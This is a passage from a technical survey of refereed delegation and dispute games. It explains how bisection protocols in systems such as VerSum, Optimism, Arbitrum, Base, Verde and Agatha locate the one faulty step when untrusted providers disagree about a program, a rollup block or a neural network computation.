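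A referee that reads every hash in order finds the first divergence. Arun and colleagues use this kind of linear scan for the operators inside one training step. Nehab and Teixeira find the first divergence without sending every hash. Each provider commits to its complete trace at the start, with two layers of trees like those of Kong and colleagues. The referee compares the providers' upper trees from the top down, going left if the left branches differ and right otherwise. Left branches match only if every state below them matches, so the search leads to the earliest disagreement.

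A provider has to hash its state after every step and store one leaf for each. To reduce this work, Nehab and Teixeira first record only one state in every 2²⁴ steps (about 17 million). They tested this on a program that calculated household electricity bills under Linux in about 10 billion instructions. Its running time rose from 109 to 250 seconds. However, with this method the referee can miss a divergence if the two traces rejoin before the next recorded state.

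### When both providers lie

When two providers disagree, the referee always convicts at least one of them, but the other's final answer may still be wrong. Suppose providers C and D both run the eight-step program from the table, and both get 13 instead of 12 at step 5. They double it to 26. C then adds 1 correctly and finishes with 54, while D gets 28 and finishes with 56. The search leads to step 7, where the referee computes 26 + 1 = 27 and convicts D. This leaves C's answer of 54, although the correct answer is 50.

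Both providers can also be wrong about the disputed step. Nehab and Teixeira's referee tests only A's claim, so if that claim is false, B wins without having its own checked. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) compares the correct next state with both claims and rejects both providers if neither matches. This catches more liars, but C would still survive because its mistake came two steps earlier.

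The same gap affects systems in which one provider posts a result and challengers dispute it. An accomplice of the provider could challenge a false result, deliberately point to a correct step, and lose. One failed challenge therefore shouldn't prevent others from challenging the same result.

### Quin

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described their protocol for a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape. Their prototype, Quin, applies the protocol to Windows programs on x86 processors. The processor's registers replace the machine's internal state and head position, the program's stack and heap memory replace the tape, and one processor instruction counts as one step.

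Quin had an overhead of seven times, according to a listener's notes in *Cryptography and Security in Clouds* on a talk given in Zurich in March 2011. The overhead depended heavily on the size of the job. For a deliberately simple method of calculating a matrix's determinant, it was 188 times for a 10 × 10 matrix and 7 times for a 12 × 12 one. The work in this method grows with the factorial of the matrix's size, so the larger matrix takes about 132 times as much. By that estimate, the total work under Quin rose only about fivefold, which suggests that most of the work for the smaller matrix was fixed overhead. Quin Executor, the project's main tool, also had large overheads of its own, according to the notes. The notes don't separate the overhead of an ordinary run from that of a dispute, so the sevenfold figure is only a rough guide.

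### More than two providers

With more than two providers, the referee can use nearly the same search. It moves low up to the midpoint if all the remaining providers agree there, and moves high down to it if any two of them differ. The search ends at a step where all of them agree on the state before it but report at least two different states after it. The referee asks each provider for an access log and removes every provider whose log doesn't lead to the state they claimed. It then repeats the search with the rest until they all report the same final state.

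Every search removes at least one provider and never an honest one. Ten providers need at most nine searches, which for 2⁴⁰ steps is up to 360 rounds of bisection. Alternatively, each provider can dispute with everyone it disagrees with at the same time. This is faster, but an honest provider may not have enough computing power to handle so many disputes. Tournaments need fewer rounds, but they have to handle liars who join the honest side and lose on purpose.

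*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* (2024) later gave versions for two and for n servers, with a program on a blockchain as referee. It proved them secure in Universal Composability, Canetti's framework for protocols that must stay secure when run alongside others.

### VerSum and data that keeps growing

Quin has to start over whenever its input changes, because even a small change early in the run can alter the memory at every later step. This is a problem for a computation over the Bitcoin ledger, which gains a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. Van den Hooff and colleagues designed VerSum to let phones and other small devices check, for example, which coins are still unspent, without downloading the ledger or relying on one server.

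VerSum runs only *purely functional* programs, in which a function's result depends on its arguments and nothing else. Instead of a sequence of memory states, each server records a history of function calls and returns. Suppose F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. The history of F(5) then has eight records:

```
1  call F(5)
2    call G(5)
3      call H(10)
4      H(10) returns 11
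5    G(5) returns 22
6    call H(5)
7    H(5) returns 6
8  F(5) returns 28
```

If a server has already computed G(5), it can copy records 2 to 5 from the earlier history. For the ledger, the function calls itself on all earlier blocks before it processes the newest one, so the server can reuse its entire previous history and compute only the new part.

When two servers disagree, VerSum's client bisects on the length of the history. It asks both servers for a hash of, say, their first four records, then of more records if the hashes match or fewer if they differ. Each hash covers the history from the beginning, so once the two histories diverge, their hashes can never match again, and the search finds the first divergence.

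The one-step check is also different. Suppose both servers agree on the first four records, but one claims that G(5) returns 22 and the other that it returns 23. The client looks back for the innermost unfinished call, which is G(5). Each return record contains the number of records its call took up, so the client can skip completed calls without reading them. It then runs G, taking the value of H(10) from the agreed history instead of computing it. It gets 2 × 11 = 22 and rejects the server that claimed 23. The client only has to run the function's own few lines, even if the function's nested calls process the entire ledger.

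Two honest servers that reuse pieces of history may assemble the same history from different pieces, and they still need to get the same root hash. An ordinary Merkle tree gives the same root, but adding one record at the front changes which records form pairs, so the server has to rebuild the tree. Trees that are easy to join can have different shapes for the same records, and therefore different roots. Van den Hooff and colleagues solved this with SeqHash, which uses the hashes of neighbouring records to decide which ones to pair. The tree's shape then depends only on the records, and an attacker can't feasibly choose transactions that make it badly unbalanced.

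VerSum was tested on a copy of the Bitcoin ledger from January 2014, with about 30 million transactions in 14 gigabytes. Building the first history took 25 hours and produced 195 million records. An ordinary Bitcoin client took 4.5 hours to process 9.1 gigabytes, so VerSum was perhaps three to four times slower per gigabyte, though the programs and machines were different. Adding a new block took 1.12 seconds on average. A dispute took less than a second if the server had the data in memory, even with 60 rounds of bisection. Clients allow no more rounds than that, because a server could otherwise keep them busy by claiming an absurdly long history.

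VerSum's disputes are fast because servers store every intermediate result instead of rerunning the computation. The stored results took up about 365 gigabytes, 26 times the size of the ledger. The data for the final check ranged from under 10 to 600 kilobytes, far more than a machine instruction needs, because one function may make a call for each of the thousands of transactions in a block. Programmers also have to write their code so that servers can reuse earlier results. For example, a function that adds up a list shouldn't pass the running total as an argument, because a change to one entry would then change the arguments of every later call, and the server couldn't reuse their results.

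## Dispute games on blockchains

When the client acts as referee, both providers have to trust it to keep accurate records and enforce deadlines fairly. A blockchain can referee in public instead. It is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, and it can run small programs called *smart contracts*. Each of those computers works out the programs' results for itself. A smart contract can referee a dispute by recording every claim, holding the players' deposits and ruling against anyone who misses a deadline.

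This repetition makes computing on the chain very expensive. In 2018, all of Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, had room for about 1,600 SHA-256 hashes per second. Arbitrum, then a research prototype, ran 970,000 per second in its virtual machine on a five-year-old laptop. Ethereum has since raised its limits, but a contract still can't rerun a long program, though it can check one step of it.

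### Results that stand unless someone objects

An *optimistic rollup* is a second, cheaper ledger built on top of a blockchain. An operator collects users' transactions, puts them in order and posts them to the main chain in compressed batches. A provider then executes the transactions on an ordinary computer and posts a hash of the resulting state (everyone's balances and contract data), along with a deposit. The main chain does not check the result. If nobody objects within a set window, the result becomes final and users can withdraw money based on it. If a challenger objects, the two sides play a bisection game and the loser forfeits its deposit (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025, *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)*).

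The window usually lasts about a week. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025), its main purpose is to stop an attacker from winning by keeping an opponent's moves off the chain.

The main chain also determines the program's input. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes the chain's basic function as ordering the transactions and publishing them, so that anyone can recompute the rollup's state without asking the operator. This gives both players the common starting point that bisection requires.

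*Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollups hold more than $55 billion in assets and together process over 250 transactions per second, compared with about 15 on Ethereum itself. These figures include rollups that use cryptographic proofs instead of dispute games.

### From a program to one instruction

Documentation from Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes a dispute system in three parts, which are a program, a virtual machine and a game. The program computes the correct result from the public transactions. Developers compile it for the virtual machine, a simple processor simulated in software, with no clock or network connection that could make two runs differ. In the game, the players bisect the machine's trace until one instruction remains, and the contract executes that instruction.

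Optimism calls its machine Cannon and maintains two versions of it. One is an emulator that runs the whole program on an ordinary computer and produces the hashes and the data for the final check. The other is an on-chain contract that can execute any single instruction. The two must behave identically, because an honest player could lose a dispute if they differed on even one rarely used instruction.

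The contract must implement every instruction the machine has, so designers prefer small instruction sets. Truebit's original design used Lanai, a simple processor architecture from Google, and Optimism uses a 64-bit version of MIPS, an architecture from the 1980s. Arbitrum's first developers designed their own machine to make the last step as cheap as possible. *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution* puts the size of Arbitrum's one-step proofs at under 500 bytes, and usually about 200.

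Arbitrum's machine had no ordinary memory. In a memory of 2³⁰ cells, each access needs a membership proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The machine instead had *tuples*, short lists of up to eight values, any of which could be another tuple. A program that needed a large memory had to build a tree of tuples. To read one of 2³⁰ cells, it went down ten levels (8¹⁰ = 2³⁰), using at least one instruction per level, and each instruction opened only one tuple. This makes the trace longer, but bisection needs only four more rounds for a trace 16 times as long. For N instructions and M memory cells, the cost of a dispute grew with log N + log log M. On a standard machine with C instructions of code, it would grow with log N + log M + log C.

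Arbitrum gave up this advantage in 2022, when it switched to Nitro. Its validators now run the transaction-processing code at full speed on ordinary processors. A second copy, used only in disputes, is compiled to a modified form of WebAssembly, the compact instruction format that web browsers run. This is probably a good trade, since a slow machine would hold up validators' everyday work, whereas the size of the final proof matters only in a dispute.

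| | Instruction set | How the players split the trace | How outside data enters | Data for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truebit (original design) | Lanai | Provider posts several roots, challenger names the first wrong one | Task is on the chain beforehand | About 4 kB for 2³⁰ memory cells |
| Arbitrum (2018) | Its own, with tuples | Provider halves the disputed stretch, challenger picks a half | Inbox of messages, whose hash the chain tracks | Usually about 200 bytes |
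| Arbitrum (Nitro) | Modified WebAssembly | By block, then by instruction | Instructions that read posted batches and hashed data | Merkle proofs for memory and code |
| Optimism | 64-bit MIPS | Players take turns, by block, then by instruction | Lookup by hash | About 1.9 kB per memory location |

The games also differ in how many messages they need. For a trace of 2⁴⁰ steps, Arbitrum's original game takes about 80 messages, because each halving needs one from the provider and one from the challenger. Optimism's takes about 40, because each move both responds to the previous claim and makes the next one. Truebit's takes about 20 if the provider posts 16 roots at a time.

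Programs on these machines need outside data, such as old balances and new transactions. Optimism's program fetches each piece by its hash. A helper program on the same computer supplies the data during an ordinary run, and a contract called the PreimageOracle supplies it in the final check. If the disputed instruction reads outside data, a player has to load that data into the contract first. The contract hashes the data, so the player can't substitute something else.

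Optimism's specification, *Fault Dispute Game*, has a player upload a piece of data that is too large for one transaction in chunks of 136 bytes, together with the hash function's internal state after each chunk. Anyone who finds a wrong state can have the contract recompute that single chunk. This is a small dispute game, but it needs no bisection because all the intermediate states are already public.

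### Machines without floating-point numbers

The prototype of Arbitrum's first machine had 64-bit floating-point numbers, but the deployed version did not. Nitro's prover replaces each floating-point instruction with a call to a library that does the same calculation using integers. Cannon has no floating-point instructions, so a compiler has to translate any floating-point arithmetic into integer instructions.

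Floating-point arithmetic is difficult to check in a contract, partly because the contract would have to reproduce it exactly. Ethereum's own machine has only integers, so to add two floating-point numbers, a contract would have to separate their digits from their exponents, align the digits, add, round, and handle every special case correctly. The rules for floating-point arithmetic also leave some results open. For example, 0 divided by 0 gives a special value meaning "not a number", and the WebAssembly standard allows several bit patterns for it, so two honest machines could store different patterns and end up with different hashes. The order of additions isn't a problem here, because a machine that executes one instruction at a time always adds in the same order.

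Rollups lose little by doing without floating-point arithmetic, since they record balances in whole numbers. A neural network would be seriously handicapped without it, because each floating-point multiplication would take dozens of integer instructions and the whole model would have to run in an emulator instead of on a graphics processor. Developers have therefore built separate virtual machines for neural networks.

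### One disputed block

Suppose a provider on a rollup like Optimism posts a root for block 1,024, counting from the last block whose root everyone accepts. The provider made an error in block 700, so all its roots from there on are wrong. A challenger who has processed the same transactions sees that the root for block 1,024 is wrong and disputes it.

The players first search for the disputed block. Ordinary rollup software already computes a root for each block, so they don't need the slow emulator yet. Each player in turn posts its own root for one block:

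| Move | Player | Posts its root for block | Reply to the previous root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Challenger | 512 | Disputes 1,024 |
| 2 | Provider | 768 | Accepts 512 |
| 3 | Challenger | 640 | Disputes 768 |
| 4 | Provider | 704 | Accepts 640 |
| 5 | Challenger | 672 | Disputes 704 |
| 6 | Provider | 688 | Accepts 672 |
| 7 | Challenger | 696 | Accepts 688 |
| 8 | Provider | 700 | Accepts 696 |
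| 9 | Challenger | 698 | Disputes 700 |
| 10 | Provider | 699 | Accepts 698 |

A player who disputes a root posts one for an earlier block, and a player who accepts it posts one for a later block. Optimism calls these moves *attack* and *defend*. The challenger also accepts the root for block 699, so the dispute is now about block 700 alone.

The players then run the program in the emulator. It receives five items:

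- a hash that fixes which main-chain data it may use
- the agreed root for block 699
- the provider's root for block 700
- the block number
- the identity of the rollup

The program executes block 700 and compares the result with the provider's root. In move 11, the challenger posts a hash of the machine's final state, in which the program has rejected that root. The provider claims that the program accepts it. If the run takes 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) instructions, another 33 moves narrow the dispute to a single instruction.

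The challenger then calls the contract's `step` function with the data for the one-step check. The contract executes the instruction, and the provider's claim fails.

Each side has a clock that runs only during its turn. Once the provider runs out of time to reply, the contract resolves the claims from last to first, treating a claim as refuted if any reply to it stands. Here the challenger's last move stands, which refutes the provider's previous claim, and so on up to the root claim for block 1,024, which is also refuted. The provider loses its deposit.

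Anyone can join either side. If an accomplice of the provider loses a challenge on purpose, an honest challenger can still refute the same root with a single separate reply.

A provider might also attach a root to the wrong block number. A challenger can refute this by sending the block's header, which contains the actual number, so no search is needed.

### A game for one task

A general machine can referee any program, but it divides even simple tasks into a huge number of steps. Capretto and colleagues show how many of these steps a game designed for one task can avoid. They consider rollups, such as Arbitrum Nova, that cut costs by posting only a hash of each batch of transactions, while a *data-availability committee* stores the batch and provides it on request. If enough committee members collude, they can post the hash of a batch that nobody else has seen. An accomplice can then post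 a result in which the batch transfers everyone's money to the colluders. Nobody else can recompute the result without the transactions, so nobody can challenge it properly.

Capretto and colleagues designed six types of challenge, each for one kind of complaint, such as an invalid transaction or one that appears twice. Some rely on a smaller game that settles whether a given transaction is at a given position in the batch's Merkle tree.

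For a batch of 4,096 transactions, the tree has 12 levels. Checking a membership proof takes a dozen hashes, but a Rust program that does this executes about 2²¹ (two million) instructions when compiled to WebAssembly. Bisecting its trace would take 21 moves per player. Capretto and colleagues instead bisect the path from the transaction to the root. The players compare the hash halfway up the path, then the one halfway along the disputed half, and so on until the contract has a single hash to compute. This takes four moves per player, since four halvings are enough for 12 levels. If the contract can compute all 12 hashes at once, only one move is needed.

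Shorter games are also easier to prove correct. Capretto and colleagues wrote theirs in about 5,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that an honest player can win every dispute about whether a batch is valid. They knew of no such proof for the general games that rollups use.

A committee's refusal to hand out a batch can't be handled this way, because it leaves no wrong step to find. The contract requires someone who vouched for the batch to post it on the chain in compressed form, and discards the batch if nobody does. To dispute whether the posted data match the original hash, the players do have to bisect the trace of a program, which is up to 2²⁷ instructions long for about 4,000 transactions.

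### Who can challenge, and who can overrule the game

OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup, opened its dispute game to everyone in June 2024, but a Security Council could restrict it to approved participants again if the system failed (Optimism, 2024). In August, after audits found serious bugs that nobody had exploited, Optimism went back to approved participants until it installed an upgrade in September.

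On Arbitrum One, only validators on an approved list could challenge results until February 2025, when a new protocol called BoLD let anyone take part. Arbitrum gives the challenge period as 6.4 days, and a dispute can add at most one more period of the same length. In July 2026, L2BEAT, a website that tracks rollups, still listed Arbitrum One as using an interactive game. Truebit has moved away from this market and now offers verification services more generally. Its *Don't just trust, verify* presents the company as a pioneer of the technology behind optimistic rollups.

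These games are mainly meant to deter fraud, so their ability to withstand a determined attacker remains largely untested. The best-documented failure, Optimism's, came from bugs. Capretto and colleagues warn that a faulty game could reject correct results or make false ones impossible to refute.

Optimism and Arbitrum don't rely on the dispute game alone. After a root wins on OP Mainnet, users must wait through a further "airgap window" before they can withdraw, during which a guardian can reject the root. Optimism also delays paying out deposits so that it can redirect them if the game's result is wrong. On Arbitrum, according to Bankless, the Security Council can override any outcome at any time.

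Users of these rollups therefore have to trust whoever can change the referee, as well as one honest challenger. Who can change the referee may matter more than the details of the game. On Base, for example, Coinbase and a separate Security Council can together replace the contracts without notice. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* describes an upgrade in June 2026 that took effect 43 minutes after Coinbase approved it, which left users no time to withdraw.

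### Proofs instead of bisection

Base used an interactive game from October 2024 until May 2026, when it switched to a system based on cryptographic proofs. Base says it switched partly because withdrawals took at least seven days. Its other reason was that every false result needed a challenger who could afford to dispute it, so an attacker with enough money might get one accepted.

In the new system, the provider processes the blocks inside a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of one of Amazon's servers designed to prevent even the operator from tampering with the computation. The environment signs each result, which covers 600 blocks and includes a root for every 30. A challenger who finds a wrong root can post a succinct proof of the correct one, and the contract checks it in a single transaction. The challenger searches alone and only has to choose among 20 roots.

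A result becomes final after five days if it has only the signature or only a succinct proof, and after one day if it has both. Usually the provider supplies only the signature, so the one-honest assumption still applies. The honest challenger must also be able to produce a proof, but needs to send only one message instead of dozens and doesn't have to wait for an opponent to reply.

The proof system could have bugs, so if someone produces two valid proofs of the same kind for contradictory results, the contract permanently stops accepting that kind of proof.

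Succinct proofs have so far replaced bisection on only some rollups. Capretto and colleagues name Arbitrum One, Base and OP Mainnet as the most prominent optimistic rollups, and of these only Base has switched. Optimism's documentation still describes bisection down to a single instruction. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* says the largest rollups have such proofs on their roadmaps, though Succinct makes the proof system Base uses and has an interest in saying so. According to L2BEAT, four smaller rollups (Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph) use the same on-chain verifier as Base. Other rollups, including Starknet and zkSync Era, have never relied on dispute games and post a proof with every result.

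Rollups are a favourable case for proofs because their programs already use only whole numbers, their blocks are short compared with a training run, and a week's delay ties up users' money.

If every result needs a proof, an attacker can try to slow down the proving. Chaliasos and colleagues designed transactions that are cheap to submit but very expensive to prove. On rollups that prove everything, these could delay final results by more than eight hours, about 94 times the normal wait, and cost the operator $42.26 per block. All the teams they contacted have since introduced at least one countermeasure. Even during such an attack, users would wait far less than the week that an optimistic rollup takes when nothing goes wrong. On Base, the same attack would probably only slow down a challenger, who has five days to produce a proof.

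## Narrowing a neural network dispute to one operator

A rollup's dispute game could in principle settle a disagreement over a neural network, but both providers would have to run at least the disputed stretch of the program one instruction at a time on a machine like Cannon. Neural networks normally run on graphics processors, which execute thousands of threads at once, so there is no single sequence of instructions to bisect. In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary execution of three image classifiers with execution on the virtual machines of earlier dispute systems, which was 620 times slower on average. They estimate that with a graphics processor the gap could reach three orders of magnitude.

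Memory is another problem. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, use a MIPS machine whose memory tree has 27 levels and 32 bytes per leaf, so it can hold 4.3 gigabytes. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model they want to run takes up about 26 gigabytes. Every write also changes hashes all the way up the tree. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, think this overhead is the main reason rollup-style games haven't worked for machine learning.

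Training already divides into larger pieces that a referee can search instead. A training run is a sequence of steps, each made up of *operators*, which are operations such as matrix multiplication on whole arrays of numbers (*tensors*). The *computational graph* shows how tensors pass from one operator to the next. In Arun and colleagues' Verde protocol, the referee finds the training step where two runs diverge and then the operator within that step.

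### Finding the training step

The client fixes the network, the starting weights, the training data and the settings, including the *optimizer*, the rule that turns each step's results into new weights. Two providers train for 8,000 steps and report different models. We assume for now that honest runs are bitwise reproducible.

The providers could hash their state after every step and send the referee the complete list, but hashing is slow for large models. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer data of a model with eight billion parameters on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing after each of 8,000 steps would take about 33 hours.

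Each provider therefore saves and hashes only 20 states during the run, one every 400 steps. If a dispute follows, they fill in the stretch where it matters:

1. Both send the hashes of their 20 saved states. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both load their state from step 4,800, repeat the next 400 steps and save a state every 20 steps. The new hashes match at step 5,040 and differ at step 5,060.
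3. Both repeat the 20 steps from 5,040 and hash every state. The hashes match after step 5,052 and differ after step 5,053.

The dispute is now about step 5,053. Over three rounds, each provider has sent 60 hashes, which total less than 2 kilobytes. Halving the run each time would have saved a few dozen hashes but taken 13 rounds, and Arun and colleagues don't think the saving justifies the extra rounds.

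The providers repeated 420 steps, and they have to repeat step 5,053 once more for the next part of the search. That makes 421 steps, or 5.3% of the run, in line with the general limit of 1/(N − 1) for N saved states per level. The price of repeating less is storage:

| Saved states per level | Share of the run repeated | Levels for 8,000 steps | Storage, weights only | Storage, weights and optimizer data |
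|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1% | 4 | 320 GB | 960 GB |
| 20 | 5.3% | 3 | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2 | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

The storage figures are for eight billion parameters at four bytes per number. Arun and colleagues count only the weights in their estimates, but a provider also needs the optimizer's data to resume training from a saved state, so the last column is more realistic. Even 9.6 terabytes fits on a few ordinary disks, which cost far less than the graphics processors needed for such a run.

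### Finding the operator

The providers now repeat step 5,053 and record every operator. The referee could run the step itself, starting from the state on which both providers agree, but it would first have to download 96 gigabytes, and it would need even more memory than that to carry out the step.

The computational graph of a network usually covers only the *forward pass*, which turns an input into a prediction. A training step also has a *backward pass*, which computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an update, which changes the weights and the optimizer's data. Arun and colleagues extend the graph to include the backward pass and the update. They also put the operators in a fixed order, with each one after those whose results it uses.

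Take a network with a single weight w = 2, which predicts y = w × x. The training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 5, the error is (y − 5)²/2, and the update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weight. One training step has seven records:

| Record | Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the input x | Training data | 3 |
| 2 | Load the correct answer | Training data | 5 |
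| 3 | Load the weight w | Starting state | 2 |
| 4 | Multiply w by x | 2, 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Subtract the correct answer | 6, 5 | 1 |
| 6 | Multiply by x to get the gradient | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Update w with rate 0.1 | 2, 3 | 1.7 |

Records 5 and 6 are the backward pass. Record 6 uses x again, so the graph needs links from record 1 to both the forward and backward passes. In a real network, each input and output is a tensor, and the record contains the tensor's hash instead of its value. The record also lists the operator, its settings and the other records it is linked to.

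Each provider hashes each of its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. For a graph with 10,000 operators, the list is 320 kilobytes. The referee compares the two lists from the top until it reaches the first mismatch. Both providers then show it their full record at that position.

This works only if the providers can't change their claims between the two searches. Suppose their earlier commitments had been plain hashes of the whole state. Provider B, who reported a false state after step 5,053, could now send a list of correct records. The referee would find no mismatch, and it couldn't tell that B's records contradict B's earlier hash, because checking that hash requires all 96 gigabytes.

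Arun and colleagues therefore define the commitment to a state as the Merkle root over all the records of the step that produced it. The referee recomputes the root from each provider's list and compares it with the root the provider sent earlier. The earlier roots differ, so the lists must differ too, and B has to defend the records it committed to.

The root also lets a provider prove where a value came from. In the example, the new weight 1.7 is the output of record 7. If the providers later disagree about the weight at the start of the next step, the honest one can show record 7 with a short membership proof.

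This requires some extra hashing. For each state a provider commits to, it has to hash every intermediate tensor of the step that produced that state, which takes longer than the 15 seconds needed to hash the weights and optimizer data alone.

### Graph, inputs or output

Once the referee has the two conflicting records, it checks which part differs. In this example, provider A is honest and provider B is not.

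**The graph differs.** B's record 7 has an update rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, or B has left out an operator or connected one to the wrong operator. The client gave the referee the network and the settings, so the referee can look up which record is right.

**An input differs.** What the referee does depends on where the input should have come from:

- If B's record 3 gives the starting weight as 2.5, the referee asks both providers for a membership proof. The root of the starting state is one they both accepted, so only A can produce a valid proof.
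- If B's record 6 uses x = 4, the referee goes back to record 1, where x was loaded. That record comes before the first mismatch, so A and B agree on it, and its output is 3.

**The output differs.** Both providers agree that record 5 subtracts 5 from 6, but B reports 2. The referee gets the inputs from a provider, checks them against the agreed hashes, and does the subtraction.

The referee has to run an operator only when the output differs. In other cases, such as when the provider trained on poisoned data or skipped a layer, the referee compares hashes or reads the client's specification. Zheng and colleagues used similar checks for inference, and Arun and colleagues extended them to training, where a provider has more ways to cheat.

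Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the model's computing resources to run one operator. They implemented the protocol in the machine learning framework PyTorch, but their published measurements are of operators that give the same bits on different hardware. It is therefore still unclear how long a complete dispute over a large training run takes.

A dispute over inference works the same way, except that there are no training steps to search.

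### Inside a matrix multiplication

Suppose the disputed operator multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, Z = XY. The three matrices together take up about 200 megabytes, and the multiplication needs 4,096³ (about 69 billion) products. A laptop can do that quickly, but a smart contract can't. According to Zheng and colleagues, multiplying even 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of whole numbers would use over 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum meters computation, when an entire block had room for 15 million.

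Arun and colleagues point out that the parties can split an operator into smaller ones and keep searching. Matrix multiplication splits especially well, because each element of Z depends on only one row of X and one column of Y:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁y₁ⱼ + xᵢ₂y₂ⱼ + … + xᵢ,₄₀₉₆y₄₀₉₆,ⱼ

Z has 2²⁴ elements, so if each provider commits to them with a Merkle tree, the referee can find one disputed element in 24 halvings. To check that element, the referee needs only one row and one column of the input matrices, which is 8,192 numbers or about 33 kilobytes, and computes 4,096 products instead of 69 billion.

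The referee must also check that the row and column belong to X and Y, so the tensor hashes in the records must be Merkle roots too. The size of the proof depends heavily on how the trees are laid out. If each leaf of Y's tree holds a column, the proof needs only 12 hashes. If each leaf holds one number and the leaves are ordered row by row, the numbers in a column are spread across 4,096 rows. The proof then needs 12 hashes for each number, or 1.6 megabytes in total.

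The split also requires a fixed order of addition, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order. Results can differ even on the same hardware. Zheng and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication in PyTorch on the same Intel processor with 4, 8 and 12 virtual cores and got three different hashes.

Fixing the order of additions still leaves plenty of work to do in parallel. In Arun and colleagues' version, a graphics processor can compute the 16.8 million elements of Z in any order, and only the 4,096 additions within each element must run in sequence. The providers can then also commit to the partial sums of the disputed element. Another 12 halvings narrow the dispute to one multiplication and one addition, much as in Truebit's matrix example.

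Other operators split differently. Softmax, for example, turns a row of scores into probabilities, and each probability depends on every score in the row, so the referee would need the entire row but no other rows.

### One neuron

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, skip the operators and search for a single neuron. A neuron's output, its *activation*, is

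aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where the sum covers all the neurons i that feed into neuron j, wᵢⱼ are the weights, and φ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With 4,096 inputs, this takes about as much work as one element of the matrix product above.

The referee doesn't need a copy of the model, only a trustworthy commitment to its weights. The game for one query then works as follows:

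1. The parties put all the neurons in a fixed order in which each one comes after its inputs.
2. For every position k, each provider pairs the activation aₖ with a hash of all the activations before it. It commits to the full list of pairs.
3. The referee bisects the list by comparing pairs. It also rejects a provider whose input neurons don't match the query.
4. The search ends at a neuron where the pairs differ although the previous pairs match. The providers open the activations and weights that feed into this neuron, and the referee computes its activation.

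Each pair includes a hash because a neuron's inputs can be anywhere earlier in the order. Unlike the state before a step in an ordinary program, a single activation doesn't contain everything the next step can use, so two providers could agree on it and still disagree on many earlier activations. For Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues work elsewhere in the paper with 192 tensors of 64 × 4,096 numbers. Searching all 50 million numbers would take 26 rounds.

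The paper sketches a proof that the correct claim always wins if one provider is honest. But the protocol as written seems to have a gap, because the referee never checks that the hash in a pair was computed from the activations on the same provider's list. A dishonest provider could work out which positions the search will visit and copy the honest provider's pairs at those positions, while committing to false activations elsewhere. When it opens those false activations as inputs to the disputed neuron, its false result passes the check.

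The gap looks easy to close by making the hash in each pair a Merkle root over the earlier activations. The referee can then check every opened input against the root that both providers accepted. It should also confirm that the root at the disputed position follows from the previous one, since a provider could otherwise report the right activation with a made-up root.

Although Anchuri and colleagues say they validate refereed delegation experimentally, they give no measurements for this game. Their experiments test a single-provider protocol from the same paper. The provider commits to its activations, and the client checks the neurons along one random path from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check 12.4 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of data. In their tests, the check reliably exposed a provider that ran a substantially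 different model.

A random path can easily miss a small change, though. If a provider alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single path catches it with probability at most 1 in 4,096. The refereed game would find the change every time, but the client would have to pay a second provider.

### Down to one addition

Zheng and colleagues wanted an Ethereum contract to act as referee, so their system, Agatha, narrows a dispute to a single *basic operation*, such as one addition. They first search the network's operators while the providers run them at full speed. The providers then expand only the disputed operator into a circuit of basic operations. Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6), for example, becomes:

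```
1 × 5 = 5       3 × 5 = 15
2 × 6 = 12      4 × 6 = 24
5 + 12 = 17     15 + 24 = 39
```

The providers commit to these lines with a Merkle tree, search for the first one that differs, and send it to the contract. The contract supports 18 basic operations and uses integer instructions to carry out the floating-point ones, following IEEE 754. Agatha identifies each operator by the Merkle root of its circuit instead of by its name, so that the order of addition is fixed.

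Expanding one operator at a time saves a lot of memory. The networks that Zheng and colleagues tested have up to 30 billion basic operations, and a circuit for the largest network would take up more than 600 gigabytes, or about 20 bytes per operation. For current language models, even one operator can be too large. The 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication has about 137 billion basic operations, which would take up 2.7 terabytes at the same rate. Narrowing the dispute to one element first would avoid building such a large circuit.

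On the three image classifiers (MobileNet, ResNet50 and VGG16), Agatha slowed ordinary execution by 3.0%. An undisputed result cost about as much as three simple Ethereum payments, while a dispute that went all the way to the contract cost about as much as 86, or 1.8 million gas. Running VGG16 once in the contract would take an estimated 90 billion gas, about 50,000 times as much as the dispute. Zheng and colleagues left training for future work.

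### Back to instructions, and on to other graphs

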